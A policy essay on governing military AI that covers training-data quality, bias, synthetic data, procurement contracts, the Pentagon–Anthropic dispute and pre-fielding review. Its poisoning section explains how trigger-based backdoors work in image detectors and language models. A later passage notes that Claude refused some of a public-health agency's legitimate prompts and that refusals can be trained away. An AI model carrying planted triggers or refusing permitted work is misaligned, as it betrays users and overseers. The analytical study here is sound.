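British policy recommends two sensible properties that conflict here. Complete data should take account of real-world distributions, while balanced data may need to over-represent rare classes so that the model learns to recognise them. If only ten in every 1,000 vehicles are military trucks, a model trained on the natural mix would see few examples of them, so engineers may well train on an even split. The UK Ministry of Defence says that when developers divide a single dataset, the parts should have the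 same characteristics as the original. A test set taken from the same evenly split data would therefore also be evenly split, and would not reflect real traffic. The policy's compulsory requirement to state data distributions is the better safeguard, provided somebody records the expected mix of traffic and reports the share of alarms that would be correct for that mix.

Training images need to cover different conditions as well as different vehicles. Four seasons, three kinds of light, four altitudes and ten vehicle types make 480 combinations. At 100 images each, that is 48,000 images, and three states of camouflage would raise it to 144,000. An inspector can count the images in each combination and find the empty ones, but will not find a condition that nobody thought to list, such as smoke from a burning refinery.

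In 2021 Defense One reported a US Air Force general's account of an experimental target-recognition program. The program was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, and it performed well under those conditions. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence scores implied about 90 per cent. The general was speaking at a public event and gave no sample size, so the figures are rough. The mismatch is still worrying, because an operator would probably use the confidence score to decide which alarms to trust.

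Conditions can also change after a system tests well. Afina and Mannsperger cite a public-health forecasting system that was highly accurate at first but later overestimated cases by 140 per cent, after which its users abandoned it. New camouflage can similarly make a vehicle detector outdated.

### Bias in military datasets

Uneven coverage can also put particular groups at greater risk. The CIGI paper gives the example of a vision program that learns to classify anyone carrying a weapon as a combatant, which may work in one region but fail in another where civilians customarily carry arms. Similarly, a model trained on footage from past operations could associate an ethnicity with fighting if most of the fighters in the footage belonged to that group.

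The paper also cites a 2020 finding by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, that Google's commercial image-recognition service labelled a handheld thermometer a "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and an "electronic device" in a light-skinned one. The demonstration used too few pictures to give an error rate, and the service was not a weapon. But military developers start from commercial models, and their systems could inherit such an association even if the developers collected no biased images themselves.

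An inspector can look for bias by comparing error rates between groups, such as how often the model flags unarmed men and unarmed women. This requires enough images of each group and labels showing who belongs to it. These may not exist, especially for people who rarely appear in military footage. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) cites the difficulty of telling a walking cane from a gun. If the test set includes no disabled people, the model can pass every comparison and still mistake a cane for a gun.

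### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model makes errors that suit the attacker. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added pictures of stop signs bearing a small sticker, the trigger, to a road-sign detector's training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The detector identified clean signs about as well as one trained on unaltered data, but it misread more than 90 per cent of the stop signs with stickers. They also retrained a poisoned detector of American signs to recognise Swedish ones. A hidden fault survived the retraining, and accuracy dropped by 25 per cent on average when the trigger appeared.

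A military version might use a painted mark that makes the model identify a tank as a bus. An ordinary test would miss this because the test pictures would contain no marked tanks. The Swedish result matters for any ministry that adapts an outside model, because retraining on its own trustworthy images may not remove a fault planted earlier.

The amount of data an attacker has to corrupt may not grow with the size of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Producing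 gibberish on cue is a simple fault, and image detectors may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to avoid rules that tolerate a small percentage of unverified data, since even 0.1 per cent of a collection of 5 million frames, the size of Ukraine's, is 5,000 frames.

British policy requires teams to analyse the risk of poisoning and to keep all data that influence a model under version control. An inspector can read the access logs, compare fingerprints and see whether anyone changed labels without authority. The CIGI paper suggests going further by testing datasets in isolated environments and having a "red team" attack them. The team could plant poisoned frames to see whether the developer's checks find them.

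A dataset's fingerprint can be used to detect only changes made after it was taken, not images that were already false when they were added. This is a growing problem for images gathered online, because AI-generated ones are increasingly hard to tell from photographs. Hidden watermarks can identify some of them, but Afina and Mannsperger point out that a missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is real unless nearly every image generator adds watermarks.

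An enemy may be able to corrupt the training data without touching a computer, since much of the footage shows the enemy's own vehicles. Suppose crews paint the same white stripe on their wooden decoys for several months. Annotators correctly label these as decoys, and the model learns that a striped tank is a decoy. The crews then paint the stripe on real tanks, which the model classifies as decoys. An audit of provenance, labels and access would find nothing wrong, because every frame was authentic and every label was correct.

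### What synthetic data can fill in

When developers lack real images, they can generate artificial ones, called synthetic data. Mantellassi writes in the UNIDIR seminar report *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* that armed forces use it to show objects from new angles and in new conditions, to cut the cost of collecting and labelling data, and to simulate attacks. A graphics program can use a three-dimensional model of a truck to produce images of it in snow, at dusk and half hidden by trees. Because the program places the truck in each image, it can label the images automatically and exactly.

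Synthetic data best fills gaps that engineers understand well enough to simulate, such as a known vehicle seen from an unfamiliar angle. It cannot supply examples of a kind of improvised armour that nobody on the developer's side has seen.

Synthetic data can also carry over errors from their source. If a generator learned from footage in which nearly all the armed people were men of one ethnicity, its new images may repeat or strengthen that pattern. Mantellassi also warns of data poisoning, of people becoming identifiable again in supposedly anonymous data, and of "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier versions of themselves stop reflecting the full range of the original data and become much less accurate.

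Some faults come from the simulation. Suppose the program draws every truck's engine as hot in thermal images, because its designer had moving trucks in mind. The detector may learn to rely on the bright patch and then miss parked trucks with cold engines. People checking the images might well consider them realistic. British policy advises developers to validate synthetic data according to how the AI uses them, since the AI can detect features that a person would ignore.

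The obvious check is to train on synthetic images and test on real ones. An inspector would learn very little from a test on more pictures from the same program, as both sets would contain the same hot engines. But developers turn to synthetic data precisely when they have few real examples. If a ministry has no footage of trucks in deep snow, it can measure how well the model handles simulated snow but must largely guess how well it handles real snow. A useful rule would reserve the few real images for testing, even though engineers will want them for training.

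### Whether removing data removes a capability

A government worried about what a model can do might order the developer to leave related material out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to release publicly. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material.

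Removing the hacking material from the training data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model kept most of its skill. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent. The new round of training would have added about 57 points with the hacking material left in, and removing it reduced that gain by about a sixth.

Details in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) help explain why. Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. The test gave the model a program's source code and a short hint, and asked it to make the program run code of the tester's choosing. That takes careful reading of code and repeated trial and error, which ordinary programming also teaches. The model was also built on the same base as Kimi K3, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its initial training.

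Filtering from the start of training seems to work better, at least for some kinds of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. This resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments). The paper measures how hard it is to restore a capability, whereas Moonshot's figures measure how much of one was missing to begin with. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* also targeted specialised biological knowledge, which a model is less likely to work out from everyday text than it is to work out hacking from programming.

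Specialised models offer a closer comparison with target recognition. Developers of some biological models have already left out data on purpose. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) was the first study to test how durable such gaps are in biological models. It trained protein models of several sizes on differently filtered data and measured how much computing it took to recover the lost ability.

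Removing training data may affect a narrow vehicle detector more sharply than it affected Kimi. A typical detector can give only the labels on a fixed list, and it lacks the general knowledge to work out a missing category. If the developer removes every tank from the training data and deletes "tank" from the list, the model cannot report a tank, however much it has learned about lorries. Newer detectors that accept a written description of what to look for might still find a tank that no military annotator ever labelled, because they are trained on a broad range of captioned pictures.

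Even with the simpler detector, removing tank images from the training data may not prevent the model from recognising tanks for long. The model has already learned to pick out edges, wheels and metal surfaces, so someone with the weights could probably teach it to recognise tanks using a modest number of labelled images. The removal would mainly delay buyers who had no such images.

Removing data can also make a weapon more dangerous. Suppose a regulator tries to stop a model from targeting medical vehicles by ordering the developer to delete all pictures of ambulances. Ambulances will still appear in the field, and the model may assign them to the most similar category in its training data, which could be armoured carriers. Developers generally need to include many correctly labelled examples of anything the model must not attack. An order to delete data makes sense for preventing a capability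 that nobody should have, such as recognising a particular person's face, but not for protecting people or objects that the model has to tell apart from targets.

### Personal data in targeting models

Personal data are a separate problem, and facial recognition is the clearest example. In 2022 the American company Clearview AI reportedly gave Ukraine a system for identifying dead soldiers, refugees and Russian personnel. It drew on more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network. Users had posted these pictures for friends and had not agreed to their military use.

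Privacy International argues that such uses take place in a regulatory vacuum. It says autonomous weapons depend on large amounts of personal data to identify and select targets, which encourages armies to keep whole populations under surveillance. It disputes that more data brings more accuracy, since large collections can also multiply noise and bias. It wants a binding treaty covering the full life of these weapons, with privacy duties written into international rules on military AI. States would have to show that their use of personal data was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and submit to independent oversight. They would also have to limit the sources of data, so that nobody could use social-media posts or commercial records for targeting without clear legal safeguards.

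Its argument is stronger for systems that look for individuals than for autonomous weapons in general. A detector that finds tanks in thermal video may need hardly any personal data, and its developer could blur faces and number plates with little loss of performance. The same duties would therefore burden that developer much less than the developer of a system that looks for individuals.

The size of the legal vacuum depends on who is handling the data. Privacy International points to defence exclusions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The CIGI paper, by contrast, holds that under the GDPR governments must justify each restriction for defence as necessary and proportionate. Privacy International relies on an article that excludes certain state activities from the regulation, while the CIGI paper relies on one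 that allows limited restrictions on activities the regulation still covers. A ministry may therefore be exempt while the company that collected the photographs for commercial purposes is not, in which case a data-protection authority could act against the company before the images reach the military.

Defence officials have reasonable objections to applying civilian data rules unchanged. Civilian data protection often relies on telling people how their data will be used and asking for consent, but an army cannot tell an enemy officer that it is studying his movements. The CIGI paper accepts that informed consent does not carry over, because military operations and data are too sensitive, and it notes that data rules may compete with the need to act quickly. Strict limits on keeping images of civilians also raise a humanitarian objection, because a model trained on few such images may be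 worse at recognising civilians, which could increase the risk to the people the limits were meant to protect.

These objections are strong against requiring consent and public notice, but much weaker against documenting sources, limiting how long a ministry keeps data, or letting security-cleared inspectors examine the records. Most of that work takes place in an office months before an operation, when a few days' delay does little harm. The need for speed is a better argument when a unit at the front retrains a model on the previous day's images. Afina and Mannsperger also ask what a military may do in wartime with information about civilians and soldiers that it gathered in peacetime. A ministry could settle this by recording the permitted purposes when it collects the data.

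An inspector could check those purposes, the legal basis for collection, the deletion dates and whether the faces are blurred. Location is harder to hide, because drone footage of a courtyard may identify the family living there to anyone who knows the village, even if no face is visible. Deleting a photograph from the dataset also does not change the weights of a model already trained on it, so the model may keep some of what it learned from the image.

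Commercial models make the problem worse because their developers have often trained them on personal information taken from the web or bought from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably keep this information from contributing to military surveillance and targeting, and that governments may need to keep both military systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial general-purpose models. They also criticise rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations set by a 2023 American executive order that has since been revoked. A small model built to find particular people would fall far below that threshold.

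With separation, ministries would lose the cheap and capable starting point that commercial models provide, and would need more military data to replace it. Separation would also not protect personal data that a ministry had collected itself. For a vehicle detector, these drawbacks may well outweigh the gain in privacy. But when a system puts names on a target list, a ministry that cannot find out whose data went into the underlying model has a good reason not to use that model.

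## Purchasing contracts and suppliers' limits on use

When a defence ministry buys a model from a private company, it usually has to write its data rules and other conditions into the contract. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, while several companies still want the work. Once its drones depend on one supplier's model, the ministry may have to pay heavily for any right it forgot to ask for, or go without that right.

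### What a ministry can obtain by contract

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) advise armed forces to turn their principles into explicit, testable requirements before inviting bids, since adding them to a finished system is costly. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures.

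A loosely written requirement can let a poor model pass. Suppose a contract requires a vehicle-recognition model to find 90 per cent of military trucks. The supplier tests it on 800 trucks filmed in summer and 200 filmed in snow. The model finds 760 of the first group and 140 of the second, or 90 per cent overall, so the ministry has to accept it. Troops who use it in snow can expect it to miss about three trucks in ten. A better clause would set a threshold for each condition, limit false alarms as well as misses, and let the ministry choose test images that the supplier has never seen. If the contract has no threshold at all, the ministry may have to pay for a model that hardly works.

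The contract should also require records that link each set of weights to the dataset used to train it. Without them, investigators may be unable to tell whether a drone attacked a bus because annotators had mislabelled buses.

To retrain a model, the ministry needs a copy of the weights, legal permission to change them, the labelled images and the training software. If the enemy covers its trucks with a new kind of netting and only the supplier may retrain the model, the ministry has to wait for the supplier's engineers and pay what the company asks. If the company has gone bankrupt, the drones will keep missing the trucks.

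A right of inspection lets the ministry run its own tests and examine the supplier's. Without it, officials have to trust figures from a company with a financial interest in the sale. But the right is of little use if the ministry lacks staff who can exercise it, and Goussac and Boulanin list a shortage of skilled staff as a common obstacle to buying military AI.

Contracts need a separate clause on model changes, especially when the supplier runs the model on its own servers and can replace it quickly. A new version might find more trucks but confuse ambulances with armoured carriers more often. The contract can require notice, early access for testing, and a right to keep or return to the old version. Without these terms, the test office's approval may apply to a version that is no longer in use.

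Even a supplier that honours all these terms may later raise its price or refuse to renew. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose designing military systems so that any one model can be replaced. The state's own software would send each task to a model, convert the answer into a common format, apply the military's rules, keep the logs and switch to another model or a simpler fallback if necessary. They suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

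Wei and Shu describe a concept and report no experiments. Replacing a model would be harder in practice than a common format suggests. Two detectors might both report "truck, 0.9", even if the first is right nine times in ten at that score and the second only six times in ten. Operators who had learned to trust a score of 0.9 from the first would make many more mistakes after a switch to the second. To be ready for a supplier's departure, a ministry would have to test the replacement in advance, train people to use it and pay for a model it might never need.

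### How well American purchasing rules cover AI

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which delivers programs in frequent small releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway's rules are clear enough about what a team should demand when the software contains a trained model.

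They devised a hypothetical programme, "Targeting AI", which combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front, where connections are poor. They then worked through the planning phase as a purchasing team would, using the official documents available in November 2025, and checked what these required on data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, life-cycle management, and human oversight. They rated coverage "explicit" where the documents imposed a direct duty or set a specific trigger, role or content requirement. "Partial" meant that the guidance was relevant but too vague for different teams to apply consistently, and "absent" meant that there was no meaningful guidance.

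Testing was the only area rated "explicit", and the other four were rated "partial". Even that rating relied on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. A team unaware of this guidance could follow the main instructions and still test the model as if it were ordinary software.

The rules require the team to write a plan for protecting sensitive information, an intellectual property strategy and a data strategy. It must also guard the data against theft and negotiate early for the rights it will need. But the rules do not specify what provenance records to require, how accurate the labels should be, how to track versions of a dataset or which data the supplier must hand over for retraining. A programme could therefore acquire a legal right to retrain its model but lack the labelled images to do so.

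For life-cycle management, a White House budget office memorandum recommends continued testing after purchase, a way to return to an earlier version, and performance standards that each new version must meet. But no document sets out how far performance may fall before the team must retrain the model, or which changes require new approval. Lugo and Davis warn that a team might treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs. The "partial" rating may be too high, because the memorandum excludes AI bought as a component of a national security system, which a targeting system probably is.

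An ordinary flight-planning program was put through the same steps to test whether the pathway was vague about everything. The rules were generally adequate for it. Its weather and aircraft data come from established owners, and its calculations do not become less accurate when an enemy changes camouflage. This makes it more likely that the gaps come from the special needs of trained models.

The ratings are the judgement of one analyst with experience of defence purchasing, and nobody else coded the documents independently. The study also covers planning for a hypothetical programme, so it cannot show what real contracts contain. An experienced office might add every missing term unprompted. Rather than rely on this, Lugo and Davis recommend a separate route for AI within the pathway, with a compulsory annex on training data and written triggers for retraining, returning to an earlier version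 and seeking new approval.

Goussac and Boulanin of SIPRI studied several countries through documents, interviews and a closed workshop. They found it difficult to establish how states carry out their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up purchasing. The pressure for speed is understandable, since the traditional process was built for hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. Goussac and Boulanin argue that faster methods can also improve control. Officials who work closely with a supplier can ask early whether they need AI at all, and a series of small purchases gives them more chances to stop. This seems right as long as someone at each decision has the authority to stop the project and a reason to use it. A team whose only target is a delivery date will probably treat the extra decisions as formalities.

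Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods. This would particularly help start-ups that have never sold to an army, because they could design their products to meet the requirements from the beginning. A single published error rate would suit few systems, though, and an exact one might help an enemy, so some figures would have to stay in classified annexes. Finally, they ask states to include procurement in international talks on military AI, because each government is now working out the same problems alone.

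### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract can restrict the buyer as well as the supplier. If a company sells a model on condition that the customer not use it for certain purposes, the company shares control over the model's use with the government. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, fought over whether a military supplier may set such conditions.

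According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

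In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

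On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (now styled the Department of War), made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a product that endangers national security would not normally also be essential to it.

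Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, Emil Michael, who was leading the talks for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

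Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue there concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. In a memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that it could not, and the government largely abandoned the argument.

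The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that two of the three judges held on 25 September that the designation was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

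The majority's concern would apply even if Anthropic had no hidden switch. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That is a fair description of large language models, but it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind. Opacity is therefore a weak reason to exclude a particular supplier, though it is a good reason to test every supplier's model.

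Both cases left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break. After the two rulings, the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from purchases covered by the surviving designation. Judge Lin's order, however, blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

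News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had nevertheless begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

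### Which limits a supplier can enforce

The dispute was about words in a contract, but a supplier's practical power depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What it can do about a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | Accounts, amount of use and sometimes the requests themselves | Block requests, change the model or close the account |
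| The customer's classified network | Little, unless the customer reports it | Invoke the contract or withhold the next version |
| Any machine, once the customer has full access to the weights | Nothing | Sue if it finds out, or withhold the next version |

In September 2025, Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it provided to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The previous month, the Guardian and its Israeli partners had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without reading the unit's files, and found evidence for parts of the report. Its other work for the Israeli military continued.

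Microsoft could thus stop a service already in use, which Anthropic could not have done on the Pentagon's networks. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had described the surveillance, even though the data was on its own servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first article. Closing an account ends the supplier's involvement in a forbidden use, but a customer with time to copy its files can continue that use with another company.

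Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude were purely contractual on the Pentagon's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not read the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. A monitor in Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The company would therefore have learned of a breach only if an official or contractor had told it.

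An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as evidence of hostility. A supplier is unlikely to be able to enforce its terms if it cannot monitor its customer and may lose the contract for asking how its product is used.

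Developers can build some limits into a language model by training it to refuse certain requests, and these refusals work on a classified network without any connection to the supplier. They can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the American public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners made a more suitable arrangement. This is a real but milder example of the problem that worried the appeals court. Testers can find many such refusals before an operation, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it.

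A model's refusals are also a crude way to enforce a limit on autonomous weapons. A request to rank ten vehicles by threat may look the same whether it comes from an analyst, an exercise or a weapon about to fire. A narrow vehicle detector cannot refuse, because it labels whatever image it receives. A customer with full access to a language model's weights may be able to train the refusals away. The supplier would then have only its licence terms, which it could enforce only if it learned of the breach.

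### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

The Pentagon holds that the government must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know that a tool will be available. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibited use. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. If an exception did require a phone call, however, it would be a serious problem during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

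This argument is a better reason to reject Anthropic's terms than to punish the company for offering them. The Pentagon could have protected its authority by letting the contract lapse and buying another model. As the legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out, the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked law and bypassed ordinary procurement channels.

"Any lawful use" is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because a use can be lawful in general but unwise with a particular model. Some of the present limits on autonomous weapons come from a Pentagon directive, which the executive branch can rewrite without Congress. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to that directive.

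Those who defend a supplier's right to refuse point to the supplier's knowledge of its own product. Anthropic trained Claude and studied how it fails, so its warning that the model was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare deserved attention even from people who distrusted the company's politics. If the government can blacklist a company for giving such a warning, other companies may withhold theirs. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a similar argument in Anthropic's request for a rehearing, which claims that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The technology industry association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), objects that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might count.

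Expertise about a model does not make a company an authority on war. Amodei understood Claude's failures better than the Pentagon did, but the Pentagon knew more about the alternatives, which might include a tired soldier or an older, more error-prone weapon. Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance was also partly moral, and technical knowledge gives a company no special standing on moral questions. Suppliers may also set limits to protect their reputations and drop them when a contract is large enough.

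Limits that let a company switch off a model in the middle of an operation might get soldiers killed. A prohibition that both sides accept before the purchase creates much less uncertainty, particularly if the contract lets the military keep using an approved version while it finds a replacement. However, the military can choose a more accommodating supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. One company's refusal may therefore delay a use and draw public attention to it, but will seldom prevent it unless the company's model is much better than its rivals'.

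A legislature could set limits that apply to every supplier and to the executive. Its members are elected and would normally debate the rules in public. A new statute would also narrow the uses allowed under every contract with an "any lawful use" clause, without renegotiation. Legislation seems the best answer to Anthropic's complaint about surveillance, which was largely that the law had fallen behind the technology.

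Legislation is slow, and lawmakers may know little about classified systems. They might define an autonomous weapon so broadly that they prohibit useful missile defences, or so narrowly that manufacturers could avoid the rule with a small design change. They might also permit uses that Anthropic refused to support, and a company would still need some freedom to decline the work. The Senate's proposed rules on autonomous weapons have not settled the matter. Until Congress does, a supplier can limit an otherwise lawful military use only if the Pentagon agrees, and since January the Pentagon's policy has been to refuse.

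## Testing, legal review and approval before a system is fielded

A defence ministry can refuse to issue a weapon to troops even after paying for it. For autonomous weapons, the main American rules on this decision are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive requires testing and a legal review of every weapon it covers. Some of these weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

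### The status of Directive 3000.09

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. On 24 July Just Security still described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public text and is probably still in force. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but it could do so in private, so a revision might exist without the public knowing.

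Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process. According to Breaking Defense, the new version imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for leaving key terms ambiguous and for still allowing waivers of the senior review.

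The next revision of the directive may change more. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes NSPM-11 as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. The memorandum also requires an annual review, which CSIS notes puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Regular revision would help the rules keep up with the technology. However, if a drone takes three years to develop, work could start under one version of the rules and the drone could need approval for fielding under a quite different one. An administration could also use any revision to drop a safeguard.

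### Four decisions before fielding

Officials have to make at least four separate judgements about a new weapon: whether it performs as specified, whether it is secure enough to connect to military networks, whether forces can use it lawfully, and whether they should have it at all. Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a weapon will pass the others. A drone might find nearly every tank in its trials but accept commands from an enemy with the right radio. Another might be accurate, secure and lawful, yet unwise to send near a tense border where a single mistaken attack could start a war.

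| Question | Who decides | Main evidence | Can officials waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it perform as specified? | The service that owns it runs the tests; the Pentagon's operational test office evaluates the programmes it oversees | Trials in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures | The directive's urgent-need waiver does not cover testing |
| Is it secure enough to connect? | An official responsible for cyber risk | Attempts to break into the system or tamper with it | The official can accept known weaknesses |
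| Can forces use it lawfully? | Military lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel taking part in senior reviews | The design, the intended use and the test results | The urgent-need waiver does not remove the duty to conduct a legal review |
| Should forces have it? | Three senior officials for some autonomous weapons, ordinary purchasing officials for the rest | All of the above, plus training and plans for use | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review |

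Operational testing means trying the weapon under the conditions in which troops will use it, against an enemy who adapts. Testers must measure expected behaviour and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also establish that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise stops or requests further instructions from an operator. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that failures will be rare and limited, which it explains as an acceptable level of risk, since the safest weapon would be one that never attacked anything. It sets no pass mark, so two honest testers could disagree about the same results, especially if the test images did not match the conditions of use.

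The operational test office evaluates the results for the programmes it oversees, but its director is not one of the officials who approve fielding. The office has a representative in the working group that supports those officials, who could still approve a weapon after reading an unfavourable evaluation.

Security decisions usually leave more room for compromise. Under the Pentagon's normal procedures, an official can authorise a system to join a network despite known weaknesses, perhaps on condition that engineers fix them by a certain date. This is reasonable for a minor fault in a maintenance program, but harder to defend for a weakness that would let an outsider replace the model on an armed drone.

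The legal review, or weapon review, determines whether the weapon complies with international law. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. The directive requires a legal review for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, and for modifications as well as purchases.

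A weapon review considers how forces are expected to use a weapon, so its conclusions may be conditional. Lawyers could find that the vehicle-recognition drone was lawful against an armoured column in open desert but not in a town full of ambulances. They would need to know how often the model confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles, so a legal review done before testing is provisional at best. A favourable review does not make every later attack lawful, and the commander still has to judge the expected harm to civilians each time.

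The urgent-need waiver applies only to the senior review, so it is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. The duties to test and to conduct a legal review appear in other parts of the directive. Under a waiver, the service would still be legally and practically responsible for that work, but three senior officials would no longer check that it was done properly, and that check may be the most important part of the process when time is short.

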